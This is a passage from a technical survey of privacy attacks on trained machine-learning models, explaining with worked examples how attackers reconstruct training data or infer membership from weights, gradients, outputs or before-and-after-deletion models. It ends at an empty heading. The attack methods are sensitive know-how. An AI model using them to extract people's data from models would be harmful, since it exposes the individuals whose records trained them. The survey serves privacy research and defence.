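With more neurons, the kinks show roughly where the training points are. Neuron j satisfies

wⱼ = aⱼ Σᵢ λᵢyᵢxᵢ and bⱼ = aⱼ Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ

where both sums run over the training points on which the neuron is active. If two neurons are active on the same margin points, the ratio bⱼ/wⱼ is the same for both, so their kinks coincide. Two separate kinks whose neurons face the same way must therefore have a margin point between them. Among any three consecutive kinks, at least two neurons face the same way, so there is a margin point somewhere between the outer kinks.

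The attacker then lists every place between those kinks where the output equals plus or minus the margin. Each of the two straight pieces contributes at most two places, unless it lies flat on the margin. This gives at most four candidates, at least one of which is a training point.

If a flat piece of the function lies on the margin, every point along it is a candidate training point. For functions that alternate between flat and sloping pieces, the researchers prove that at least one of the two kinks at the ends of the sloping piece is a training point. If neither were, changing the kinks slightly would give a network with smaller weights that still classified every training point with the required margin. The proof also assumes that the weights are a local optimum of the margin problem and that one neuron is active on all the training points.

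Together, these cases give the attacker a finite list in which at least a quarter of the candidates are training points, regardless of n and the width, though the attacker does not learn which ones. A version without the two extra assumptions works only where neighbouring pieces are not flat on the margin. If the weights are slightly wrong, each candidate becomes a short interval, as long as the slopes and neuron weights are not too close to zero.

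This result still holds when points are split. A single non-zero training point spans a one-dimensional input space, so no perpendicular direction exists. On a sloping piece, any split moves the new points off the margin, and an attacker who knows the margin can reject them.

### Random neurons

Trained neurons lie in the span of the margin points, but random neurons point in all directions. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (Wang, Lee and Lei, 2023) shows how much these random directions help an attacker. It studies federated learning, in which users keep their data and send a central server only the gradient of the loss on a small batch. The attacker is the server, which chooses the weights at which the user computes the gradient. It sets every output weight to 1/m and draws the first-layer weights from a standard Gaussian.

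The gradient with respect to output weight j is then, up to a constant factor,

gⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢ φ(wⱼ · xᵢ)

where rᵢ is the network's error on point i. The attacker wants the tensor Σᵢ rᵢ xᵢ ⊗ xᵢ ⊗ xᵢ, which would appear in the third derivatives of this function with respect to wⱼ. Stein's lemma gives their average without any differentiation. In one dimension, it says that for a standard Gaussian z, the average of g(z)(z³ − 3z) equals the average of g‴(z). If g(z) = z³, for example, both averages are 6. The attacker multiplies each gⱼ by a similar polynomial in wⱼ, averages over the neurons, and decomposes the resulting tensor to find the inputs.

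For linearly independent inputs of length 1, Wang and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks like √(d/m), up to factors that depend on the batch and the activation. A width m somewhat above d is therefore enough, but their guarantee covers only batches of up to about d^(1/4) points, which is about seven for CIFAR-10 photographs. They tested the method on two perpendicular inputs and a network of width 5,000, and the error was small for tanh, the sigmoid and z² + z³. As in the trained networks, the attacker recovers only a weighted sum from a linear activation and only a matrix from a squared one. With ReLU, the third-order average is zero by symmetry, so the attacker uses a fourth-order tensor.

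This attack involves no training, so its results do not apply directly to trained classifiers. But gⱼ has the same form as an entry of θ* in a random-feature model, so the tensor method might also work on such models when they are trained on a few points. The proof would have to allow for coefficients that depend on V.

### Why the results differ

No published theorem compares the cubic and ReLU results, but their equations suggest why they differ. Within an activation region, a ReLU network's gradient is linear in the input, so the weights determine only a total for each region. With a cubic activation, the gradient is nonlinear everywhere, so splitting a point changes the tensor, and a sufficiently varied set of neurons is enough to detect the change.

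When the neurons are not varied enough, the cubic network has the same problem as the ReLU network. One example is a single cubic neuron with w = (√3, 0) and a = 1, trained on (1, 0). The points (1, t) and (1, −t), each with half the original coefficient, again satisfy the same equations for every t. This doesn't contradict the theorem in *Data Reconstruction*, which requires a rank of three for two-dimensional inputs, because a single neuron gives a rank of one.

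A random ReLU neuron can detect this split. A feature with v = (0, 1) contributes zero at the original point. For positive t, its contributions at (1, t) and (1, −t), each with a coefficient of 1/2, add up to t/2. This helps explain how Iurada and colleagues could recover photographs from ReLU random features when p was well above dn. It also suggests that the ambiguity affects attacks that use random initial weights less than attacks on the final weights alone. The subspace attack of Tansley and colleagues excludes perpendicular splits because it searches only within the subspace of the first layer's change. Random initial weights make it likely that this subspace contains all the training inputs.

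For an attacker with only the final weights, prior knowledge can remove some of the false solutions. Suppose inputs have three coordinates and the network is the single ReLU neuron with w = (1, 0, 0), a = 1 and no bias. All of these datasets satisfy its stationarity equations:

| Dataset | Coefficient of each point | Output on each point | Length of each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
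| (1, t, 0) and (1, −t, 0) | 1/2 | 1 | √(1 + t²) |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 5/6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 5/6 | 0.6 | 1 |

An attacker who knows that the inputs have length 1 can rule out the points (1, t, 0) and (1, −t, 0) unless t is zero. If the attacker also knows that the margin is 1, only (1, 0, 0) remains. But if the margin is 0.6, the last two datasets fit equally well, as does any other pair of opposite points on the same circle, so the attacker cannot identify the training data even by knowing the number of points, their lengths and the margin.

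Limits on pixel values restrict how far the points can move, but they do not make the solution unique either. If every coordinate lies between −1 and 1, t can still take any value in that range. For 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, at least 2,972 independent pixel patterns are perpendicular to all of them. In the exact limit, an attacker could add a faint version of such a pattern to one copy of a photograph and subtract it from another, and the two copies would fit the weights as well as the original. Only knowledge of what photographs normally look like would give the attacker a reason to prefer the original.

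## Membership inference and attackers who know part of the data

In membership inference, the attacker already has all d numbers of a candidate record and only has to decide whether it was in the training set. This may be possible even for an attacker who cannot tell a training photograph from a slightly altered copy. Other attackers have most of the training set, or two versions of the model, and want to recover one missing record. All of these attackers have far fewer unknowns to find than one who starts with only the weights.

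### Membership advantage

To score a membership test, a researcher trains a model and tosses a coin. Depending on the result, the attacker receives either a random training point or a fresh point from the same distribution, and has to guess which it is. The membership advantage, a measure from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), is

Adv = P(flag | training point) − P(flag | fresh point)

where "flag" means that the attacker guesses "training point". The first term is the true-positive rate and the second is the false-positive rate. Random guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect test has an advantage of 1.

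The advantage is an average, so it can hide the exposure of a few people. A test that flags 1% of training points and no fresh points has an advantage of only 0.01, but every flag is correct. If a test instead flags 60% of training points and 50% of fresh ones, its advantage is 0.1, but each flag is only weak evidence that the point was in the training data. Many researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found that some training points stay vulnerable even in models that are not overfitted.

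Any reconstruction attack with few false outputs also gives a membership test, which flags a candidate if it lies close to one of the outputs. The true-positive rate is the share of the training set that the attack recovered, and the false-positive rate is the chance that a fresh point lies close to an output. False outputs must be few because a list of every possible image contains the whole training set but flags every candidate. Balle and colleagues point out that if the attacker only has to choose between two candidates, a reconstruction error below half the distance between them is enough, since the reconstruction is then closer to the true candidate.

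Reconstructing training data with a membership test is harder than testing membership with a reconstruction attack, because a membership test can only check candidates it is given. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* describes a similar asymmetry for attribute inference, in which the attacker knows part of a record and guesses the rest. An advantage at guessing the attribute implies a membership advantage, but the paper has no result in the opposite direction.

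### Advantage grows with the number of parameters

Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *Parameters or Privacy*, calculated the best possible membership test for linear regression. Each input has d independent Gaussian entries, and the label is a random linear function of them plus noise of variance σ². The model uses only the first p entries and has the smallest weights that fit every training label exactly. The attacker sees an input and the model's output on it, and knows the number of training examples n, the training method and the data distribution, but not the weights or the input's label. An attacker who had the label could identify training examples easily by checking whether the output matched it.

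On a training point, the output equals the label, which has a variance of about 1 + σ². On a fresh point, when d is much larger than p, the variance is about

(1 + σ²) / (p/n − 1)

The two are equal at p = 2n, where the attacker can do no better than guess. Beyond that, outputs on fresh points shrink towards zero, so the best test flags an input when the output is far from zero. The formulas give these rates:

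| p/n | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | – | 0 |
| 3 | 41% | 24% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 60% | 12% | 0.48 |
| 101 | 83% | 3% | 0.80 |

The membership inference advantage tends to 1 as p/n grows, even though the training inputs cannot be reconstructed from the same models. The weight vector θ is a single weighted sum of the training inputs, and p numbers cannot determine n inputs of at least p numbers each.

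However, the regression models in this theorem predict badly. At σ = 1, the noise level in the experiments, the paper's error formula gives every overparameterised model a mean squared error above 2, while a model that always outputs zero has an error of exactly 2. The theorem describes models that have memorised their labels and learned almost nothing else, which favours the attacker.

Tan and colleagues also tested random ReLU features, with n = 100, d = 5,000 and σ = 1. They retrained the model many times with and without a chosen point, and compared the distributions of its output on that point to find the best test for membership. Averaged over 20 points, the advantage again grew with p once p was well above n. It also grew in a model that fits a curve through measurements taken at irregular times. A successful attack on that model could reveal whether a patient visited a hospital at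 a particular time.

Ridge regularisation (weight decay) made membership inference easier in highly overparameterised linear regression. It shrinks the outputs on both training points and fresh points, and the two output distributions become easier to tell apart.

### Regularisation can reverse the trend

*A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (Tan, LeJeune and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It studies classifiers and varies the regularisation strength with the size of the model.

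Their main theorem describes how logistic regression treats a training point. Let u be the output that the model would give if training had left the point out. The actual output z satisfies

z = u + κ(y − s(z))

where y is the label, 0 or 1, s is the sigmoid function, and κ measures how strongly one point can pull the model towards its label. For example, take a point with label 1 to which a model trained without it would assign a probability of 0.5. Including the point in training raises the probability to 0.66 if κ is 2 and to 0.89 if κ is 20. A membership test detects this pull, so a small κ protects the training data.

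At any fixed ridge strength, the advantage still tends to 1 as p/n grows, even for an attacker who flags every point whose loss is below a fixed threshold. The reversal appears when the developer strengthens the regularisation as the model grows. The researchers also trained neural networks of different widths on shopping records and on CIFAR-10. Wider networks had lower test error when the researchers stopped training at a given membership advantage, and a lower advantage when they stopped it at a given test error.

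| | Linear regression (2022) | Classifiers (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sees | Input and output | Input, label and output |
| Data in the theory | All features equally informative | A few informative features and many weak, irrelevant ones |
| Regularisation | None, or fixed ridge | Ridge or early stopping, adjusted to the model's size |
| Models compared at | Equal regularisation | Equal test error or equal advantage |
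| Effect of more parameters | Advantage rises | Advantage can fall |

The results are compatible, because a large model can memorise more but can also reach a given accuracy before it has memorised much. A developer who stops training at the best validation accuracy does not get this benefit. In the same experiments, networks trained that way generally became both more accurate and more exposed as they grew wider. Training for longer than necessary also increases exposure, since the attacker's advantage kept rising after the test error had levelled off.

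### Training points on the margin, fresh points below it

For two-layer ReLU classifiers, Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that a membership test can succeed with high probability when the data are high-dimensional and nearly orthogonal. Suppose the trained weights satisfy the KKT conditions exactly. Substituting the stationarity equations into the network gives its output on any input x:

f(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ Sᵢ(x) (xᵢ · x + 1)

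Here Sᵢ(x) is the sum of aⱼ² over the neurons active on both xᵢ and x, and the 1 comes from the first-layer biases. The output therefore depends on how much x overlaps with each training point.

For random inputs of length √d, the overlap xᵢ · x is d if x is the training point xᵢ itself, and only about √d in size if x is an unrelated input. If n is much smaller than √d, all the unrelated overlaps together are small compared with d. This has two consequences:

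- Every training point lies on the margin. If λₖ were zero, the output on xₖ would consist only of small contributions from other points and would fall short of the margin, which the KKT conditions forbid. So λₖ is positive, and complementary slackness puts xₖ on the margin.
- A fresh point falls far below the margin. Its output is at most of order n times the largest overlap between two training points, divided by the smallest squared length, as a fraction of the margin. This fraction tends to zero as d grows.

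Most of the proof goes into showing that no coefficient is large enough to upset these estimates. The labels can be arbitrary.

With a single query, the attacker computes |f(x)| and checks whether it equals the margin. An attacker who doesn't know the margin can find it from one leaked training point. Even a rough range for the margin is enough if the data are slightly closer to orthogonal.

In experiments, the researchers trained networks with 10,000 hidden neurons on n = 20 points from a mixture of two Gaussians. The theory suggests that d should be at least about n², or 400, but nearly all of the 5,000 test points were below the margin at d = 100, and about 80% were at d = 20. For CIFAR-10, √d is only 55, and photographs are far from orthogonal, so the theorem itself has little bearing on image classifiers of ordinary size.

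This test would not help an attacker search for the training data. When there are fewer training points than dimensions, the splitting argument of Refael and colleagues applies, so many other datasets satisfy the same equations with every point exactly on the margin. The test would flag all of these false points as training data. Its false-positive rate is low for fresh draws from the data distribution, but not for inputs an attacker has constructed to reach the margin.

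### Scoring candidates with the stationarity equation

*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) turns the margin attack of Haim and colleagues into a membership test. It keeps the stationarity equation that Buzaglo and colleagues use for several classes, but fixes the inputs to a pool of candidate images, leaving only the coefficients unknown. Training images should receive large coefficients and other images small ones.

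An attacker who has a pool of candidate images has far fewer unknowns to find. Reconstructing the 25,000 training photographs of the target network, ResNet-18, would mean finding about 77 million numbers from about 11 million weights, whereas scoring a pool of 80,000 candidates means finding 80,000 coefficients. The equations are also linear in these coefficients, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum between images.

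The attack first discards candidates that the network misclassifies, because the network is more likely to classify training images correctly. It then splits the weights into blocks of about 150,000, solves for the coefficients within each block, and averages the results. Averaging helps because an image from outside the training set may get a large coefficient in one block by chance, but rarely in many.

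Golbari and colleagues compared ImpMIA with LiRA, a leading attack that trains many reference models and compares their losses on a candidate with the target model's loss. In the main test, the attacker didn't know the training settings or how many candidates were members, and most of the non-members came from other image collections. The table gives the share of training images that each attack identified.

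| Training data | False-positive rate | ImpMIA | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 2.76% | 0.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 1.41% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.01% | 14.86% | 7.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 5.26% | 2.36% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.01% | 5.32% | 2.27% |
| CINIC-10 | 0 | 2.47% | 0.66% |

On CIFAR-10, a detection rate of 2.76% means the attack correctly flags about 690 of the 25,000 training images. It also wrongly flags five or six of the 55,000 other candidates. The attack misses nearly all members at this threshold, which the theory partly predicts, since points off the margin have coefficients of zero.

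LiRA did better than ImpMIA when the attacker knew the training settings and the composition of the pool. With this knowledge, it identified 7.59% of the CINIC-10 training images at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, compared with 3.67% for ImpMIA. ImpMIA has the advantage of not requiring this knowledge, but it requires the weights and a pool that includes a good part of the training set.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that researchers often exaggerate the success of membership attacks by training the target models on small subsets of the available data, which causes overfitting. This criticism applies here to some extent, because each target network trained for 400 epochs on only 25,000 images.

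### From a membership test to reconstruction

To reconstruct data with a membership test, an attacker needs a list of candidates that contains the training points, and false flags must be so rare that even a long list produces almost none. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, by Amnon Levi and Yuval Dagan, gives conditions under which this works. The setting is a game that strongly favours the attacker:

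1. The attacker designs a family of data distributions. Chance selects one of them, and the attacker learns which.
2. The attacker draws N = n²/δ candidates from it, where δ sets the acceptable probability of failure.
3. The training set consists of n random draws from these candidates, and the developer trains a model on it.
4. The attacker runs the membership test on every candidate and outputs those that it flags.

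Suppose the test flags a share q of the training points on average, and its false-positive rate is at most of order δ²/n². Then, with probability 1 − O(δ), the output contains only training points. If δ is much smaller than q, the expected number of points recovered is of order qn.

The proof is mostly counting. The expected number of false flags is at most N times the false-positive rate, which is of order δ. There are also enough candidates that the training set probably contains no repeats, so each flagged training point is distinct.

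For n = 100 and δ = 0.01, the list has a million candidates and the false-positive rate must be around 10⁻⁸. A test with ImpMIA's rates on CIFAR-10 would fall far short, flagging about 100 false candidates and fewer than three of the 100 training points.

The theorem assumes that the attacker chooses the candidates from which the developer draws the training data, so it doesn't apply directly to a fixed set of photographs. Without such a list, the attacker would have to test a grid of points covering the space of images. Even with only two values for each number in a CIFAR-10 photograph, the grid would have about 10⁹²⁵ points, and the false-positive rate would have to be below about 10⁻⁹²⁵. The test would also have to recognise a training photograph from the nearest grid point, which might look quite different.

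Levi and Dagan show that the attacker doesn't need to test every candidate in one special case, where the model estimates the direction of the data's mean. They divide an exponentially large set of possible inputs into N categories, constructed so that the attacker can compute a single candidate per category from the trained model. For any sufficiently accurate learning algorithm, there is then a distribution of this kind on which the trained model reveals a constant fraction of its training points. However, the theorem requires d to be at least of order n⁸, up to logarithmic factors, which is 10¹⁶ for 100 training points.

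The distribution also has to depend on the learning algorithm. If it were fixed and known in advance, a developer could compute the best model for it beforehand and release that model whenever the training data looked typical. The release would then reveal only that the data looked typical. Levi and Dagan prove that such an algorithm can also be accurate on all other distributions, given far more training data than their reconstruction theorem allows.

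### An attacker who knows every point but one

An attacker may have most of the training set instead of a list of candidates. Balle and colleagues study an informed attacker, who knows the training algorithm, the released weights and all the training points except one. They acknowledge that such an attacker is unrealistic, but a defence that works against this attacker also works against weaker ones.

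For a generalised linear model, the attack is a short calculation. The model outputs s(x · θ), where s is the identity for linear regression and the sigmoid for logistic regression. Let rᵢ = s(xᵢ · θ) − yᵢ be the error on point i, and let c be the strength of the weight penalty. At the minimum of the training objective, the gradient is zero:

Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ + cθ = 0

The attacker can compute every term except the one for the missing point (x, y). Moving the known terms to the other side gives

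r x = v, where v = −cθ − Σ (known points) rᵢxᵢ

If the model has an intercept, the first entry of every input is 1. The first entry of v is therefore r, and dividing v by r gives x. The label is then y = s(x · θ) − r.

For example, suppose a linear regression without a penalty has θ = (1, 1), so it predicts 1 + u for an input (1, u). The attacker knows two of the three training points:

| Point | Input | Label | Prediction | Error r | r × input |
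|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | (1, 0) | −3 | 1 | 4 | (4, 0) |
| Known | (1, 1) | 8 | 2 | −6 | (−6, −6) |
| Missing | ? | ? | ? | ? | (2, 6) |

The last column must add up to zero, so the missing entry is (2, 6). The error is therefore 2, the input is (1, 3), the prediction is 4, and the label is 4 − 2 = 2.

The model's d weights give d equations. There are also d unknowns, the d − 1 remaining entries of one input and its label, regardless of the number of training points n. An attacker who knew none of the n points would have the same d equations but about dn unknowns.

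The attack does not depend on overfitting, but it fails if the attacker is missing even two points, because the attacker then learns only their weighted sum, r x + r′x′. The attack also fails if the model fits the missing point exactly, because r is then zero and so is v.

An interpolating random-feature model fits every point exactly, so an attacker who knows all but one of the training inputs would instead use the minimum-norm equation θ* = Σᵢ αᵢφ(Vxᵢ). The unknowns are the n coefficients αᵢ and the d − 1 free coordinates of the missing input, assuming its length is known. For the 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of Iurada and colleagues, that makes 3,171 unknowns, compared with 307,200 if the attacker had none of the photographs. By this count, the attacker might be able to recover the last photograph from a model with about 3,200 parameters, though no theorem guarantees it.

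For neural networks, Balle and colleagues train a second network, the reconstructor, to recover the one training image the attacker doesn't know. The attacker first trains thousands of shadow models, each on the known points plus one image of the attacker's own. The reconstructor learns to produce the added image from a shadow model's weights, and the attacker then applies it to the weights of the released model. The researchers count the attack as successful if the average squared pixel error is lower than for the most similar image the attacker already had.

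| Condition | MNIST error | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar image the attacker already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Standard attack | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Attacker sees only the model's outputs | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Released model uses ReLU | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Attacker doesn't know the initial weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The attack reconstructed photographs from a CIFAR-10 classifier with only 55,000 weights. The training set of about 5,000 photographs contains some 15 million numbers, so the weights could not have determined all of it, but a single photograph has only 3,072. The released models were barely overfitted, with a gap between training and test accuracy below 1% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. The attacker needed the initial weights, as in the attacks on two-layer networks that use the change in the weights, but didn't need to know which random batches the developer had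 used.

### Comparing a model before and after a deletion

The informed attacker needs the other training points only to work out what they contribute to the equation. A second version of the model can provide much of the same information. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) consider a company that retrains its model without one person's record after that person asks for their data to be deleted. The attacker compares the weights before and after.

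For linear regression, let θ⁺ be the weights before the deletion, θ⁻ the weights after it, and C = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ + cI, where the sum includes the deleted point (x, y). The two models satisfy

Cθ⁺ = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

(C − xxᵀ)θ⁻ = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ − yx

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

C(θ⁺ − θ⁻) = (y − x · θ⁻) x

The right-hand side is the deleted input multiplied by a number, the new model's error on that input. If the model has an intercept, the attacker again divides by the first entry to remove this number.

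In the three-point example, deleting the point (1, 3) with label 2 changes the weights from θ⁺ = (1, 1) to θ⁻ = (−3, 11). C has rows (3, 4) and (4, 10), so C(θ⁺ − θ⁻) = (−28, −84), and dividing by −28 gives (1, 3).

The attacker doesn't know C, but can estimate it from public records that follow the same distribution. Any overall scale factor cancels in the division. The attack is much more realistic than the informed attack because the attacker doesn't need any training points.

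Bertran and colleagues tested the attack on models that predict income from US census data. Before any deletion, LiRA did little better than chance on linear models of these data, so an attacker could hardly tell whether a person was in the training set. After a person had their record deleted for privacy, the attack recovered it almost perfectly from linear regression.

The attack also works on random-feature models. The same formula recovers the deleted point's feature vector, and the attacker then searches for an input that produces it. With 4,096 random Fourier features, which use cosines as the activation, the reconstructed CIFAR-10 photographs resembled the deleted ones and were closer to them than either of two baselines built from public images. The attacker has to recover only the 3,072 numbers in one photograph, which is fewer than the 4,096 weights for each output, although the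 whole training set contains far more numbers (dn) than the model has weights.

For other losses, the researchers replaced C with an estimate of the loss's second derivatives. This made the equation approximate, and the results were less accurate. Against support vector machines with random features, the attack did about as well as choosing the public record whose prediction had changed most.

An attacker can sometimes recover training data without access to the weights. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) shows this for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. By querying the classifier before and after a deletion, an attacker can completely reconstruct the deleted point.

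Imperfect deletion was not to blame for the results of Bertran and colleagues, since they retrained every model from scratch. A company could make the attack harder by processing several requests at once. For linear regression with one output, the same subtraction then gives

C(θ⁺ − θ⁻) = Σₖ (yₖ − xₖ · θ⁻) xₖ

where the sum runs over the deleted points, so the attacker obtains a blend of their records. An attacker who already knows all but one of those records can still solve for the last.

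## Memorisation, differential privacy and limits on what can be recovered

Most people would say that a model has memorised a photograph if someone can recover it from the weights, as the informed attacker did. But researchers also use "memorisation" for two weaker properties, and a model can have either without revealing any of its inputs.

### Three meanings of memorisation

Memorisation can mean fitting the labels. A random-feature model can do this once p exceeds n, and Iurada and colleagues cite a proof that networks with only about √n parameters can classify n well-separated points.

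Vitaly Feldman defines a training point's memorisation score as how much more often models output the point's label when trained with the point than when trained without it. Suppose someone has labelled a photograph of a truck "frog". If 98% of models trained on the photograph output "frog" for it, but only 3% of models trained without it do, its memorisation score is 0.95.

Memorisation in the strongest sense means storing the training inputs so that someone can compute them from the weights. In the experiments, a random-feature model needed about dn parameters to store a whole training set this way.

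A model can have any of these properties without the others:

- A straight line through (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) fits all three labels. Deleting any one point leaves the line unchanged, so no label depends on its own point.
- A lookup table holds a 64-bit fingerprint of each training photograph and an arbitrary one-bit label. It fits every label, and each label depends on its photograph's presence. But for 100 photographs the table takes up 6,500 bits, and a single CIFAR-10 photograph has 24,576.
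- A nearest-neighbour classifier that takes a vote among the three closest training points contains every training input. It still gets a mislabelled point wrong if the two nearest neighbours outvote it.

Confusing these meanings can lead to wrong conclusions about privacy. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) trained face recognisers on randomly permuted labels. One network fitted 99.6% of its training labels but classified only 0.1% of new photographs correctly. Model inversion failed on this network, and they concluded that rote memorisation does not drive leakage. But model inversion produces class prototypes, and a class of randomly chosen faces has no common features. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the weights lack information about individual photographs. In the attacks on weighted sums, the labels affect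 only the coefficients, so random labels would not by themselves prevent recovery.

### Tasks that force a model to store its inputs

For some tasks, every accurate model has to store a large part of its training data. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proves this for tasks in which many classes have only one training example.

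In one of these tasks, each input is a list of d bits. Every class fixes a few of the bits and leaves the rest random, and the learner isn't given the positions of the fixed bits. Suppose d is 10,000, there are 100 classes with one example each, and every class fixes 400 bits. A new input agrees with its own class's example on the 400 fixed bits and about half of the other 9,600, for a total of about 5,200. It agrees with any other example on about 5,000 bits, give or take 50. The difference of about 200 bits is usually enough to identify the class.

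Suppose the learner saves space by keeping only 1,000 bits of each example. The right class has about 520 matches and a wrong one about 500, give or take 16. Around ten of the 99 wrong classes will typically match at least as well as the right one. The learner therefore has to keep most of each example, even though 96% of the bits are irrelevant.

The general theorem is that a learner with close to the lowest possible error must retain a constant fraction of all nd bits in the training set. This excludes anything an observer could learn from the exact data distribution. The theorem doesn't provide an attack, but Brown and colleagues also attacked logistic regression and neural networks trained on such data. Using only queries, they searched for the input that each model assigned to a given class with the highest probability. On average they recovered over 97% of the bits of examples that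 were alone in their class. This form of attack, called model inversion, works here because the prototype of a class with one example is that example.

A model has to store less when it has more training data. Two examples of the same class disagree on about half of the random bits, which shows that those bits are irrelevant. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) proved in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* that with k examples of a class, the amount a model has to store falls roughly like d/4ᵏ for this task. For recognising points from a Gaussian cluster, it falls only like d/k.

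These results are lower bounds on what an accurate model must store, and a model may store much more. The experiments recovered training photographs from random-feature models with more than dn parameters, although nobody had shown that telling frogs from trucks requires storing any photographs.

### The storage argument

Iurada and colleagues suspect that full recovery is impossible when p is far below dn because the weights can't hold enough information. If each of p weights has b bits, there are at most 2^(bp) possible weight vectors. A deterministic attack returns one answer for each vector, so it can be right for at most that many datasets. The random matrix V doesn't help, however large it is, because it is independent of the data.

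For the 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, the calculation is

100 × 3,072 × 8 bits = 2,457,600 bits = 76,800 weights of 32 bits

If every pixel value were equally likely, an attacker with only 70,000 weights would recover all the photographs exactly with a probability below 2^(−217,000). This bound allows the photographs to be recovered in any order, which saves only 525 bits.

That limit is a quarter of dn. Between that limit and dn, the storage argument doesn't explain why the attack failed. Counting equations explains it, but only if the pixels can be any real numbers. Pixels are whole numbers, so one equation can determine several of them. For example, if x₁ + 256x₂ = 1,000 and both pixels lie between 0 and 255, then x₁ is 232 and x₂ is 3. The gradient-based attack can't use the fact that pixels are whole numbers, because it treats them as continuous.

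The argument also assumes that the data are incompressible. An attacker who knew that the training set consisted of 100 of the 50,000 public CIFAR-10 training images would face only a membership problem, and could identify the set from about 1,036 bits, or 33 weights. Knowing only what photographs look like helps less than this, but it still lowers the limit by an amount that nobody knows exactly.

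Approximate copies also need less space. For Gaussian inputs whose entries have variance 1, the root-mean-square error with R bits per entry is at least 2^(−R). With p = dn/10 and 32-bit weights, R is 3.2 and the error could be as low as 0.11, which is small enough for a good copy. By this argument, the error should fall gradually as p grows, but in the experiments it dropped fairly sharply near dn.

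Finally, the limit applies to the dataset as a whole. A single photograph fits in 768 32-bit weights, and Iurada and colleagues acknowledge that a model too small to store every point may still store some. They expect outliers to be the most likely to be stored, and suggest studying heavy-tailed data, which their theorems exclude.

### How many bits a weight holds in practice

A 32-bit weight rarely contains 32 bits of information about the training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information small language models stored about random text they were trained on. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly at random from 2,048 options, so it contained exactly 704 bits and had no pattern to learn. The researchers calculated how many fewer bits were needed to encode the training sequences using the trained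 model. With more training sequences, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average amount stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These are lower bounds, since the models might store more with better training.

Other measurements differ considerably. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter in a test with random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits for an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a finished language model. That figure may be too low, because the largest dataset gave the highest reading.

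At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing the 100 photographs would take about 683,000 weights, or 2.2dn. This is close to the observed threshold, but the match is probably a coincidence. The 3.6-bit figure comes from multi-layer models trained with Adam, and it counts only information that improves the model's predictions. An attacker who has the weights of a random-feature model can use the weighted-sum equation directly, whether or not the information in it affects predictions.

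Capacity still grows roughly in proportion to p, and most of a weight's precision is still unavailable for storing data.

An attacker who can only prompt a language model is in an even weaker position. Morris and colleagues found cases where a membership test scored 0.97 (0.5 is chance), but prompting with the start of a training sequence never produced the rest. The membership score depended on the model's capacity per training sequence. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1.56 billion parameters has a capacity of 297 bits per sequence when trained on 18.9 million sequences, and the test scored 0.96. With 170.7 million sequences, the capacity is only 33 bits per sequence, and the score fell to 0.55.

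### Smooth fitting and non-robust features

The number dn also appears in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a model's output. Iurada and colleagues cite a theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke that fitting noisy labels with a smooth function requires p to be at least of order dn. For inputs of length 1, the function's steepest slope is at least about √(dn/p), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 photographs and 3,072 parameters, the slope would have to reach about 10 somewhere.

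Iurada and colleagues see this as a sign of an inherent connection between robustness and reconstruction. However, having enough parameters for a smooth fit doesn't guarantee one. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (2023) proves that random-feature models remain non-robust at any size, whereas NTK models with an even activation become robust once p is large enough. This may be because a random-feature model approaches a fixed function, given by its limiting kernel, as p grows. If that function is steep, adding neurons can't flatten it. Training data can therefore be recovered from random-feature models above dn even though the models aren't robust, so the shared threshold doesn't mean that one property causes the other.

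Torp and colleagues argue that a classifier resists model inversion when it relies on non-robust features, which are patterns that help classify new images but are unstable and mean nothing to people. Across several existing defences, a linear function of robustness to adversarial examples closely predicted the attack's success (R² = 0.95). When they trained a face recogniser to rely on non-robust features, the share of inverted images that a separate network assigned to the right person fell from 84% to 6.5%, but the recogniser became more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

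This is good evidence about class prototypes but much weaker evidence about individual photographs. In another of their experiments, inversion worked about as well after they deleted over 97% of the pixels in every training image, so the attack can't have depended on the details of particular photographs. Non-robust features are also unlikely to stop an attack on the weights, since random-feature models are non-robust and their inputs can still be recovered.

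### Differential privacy

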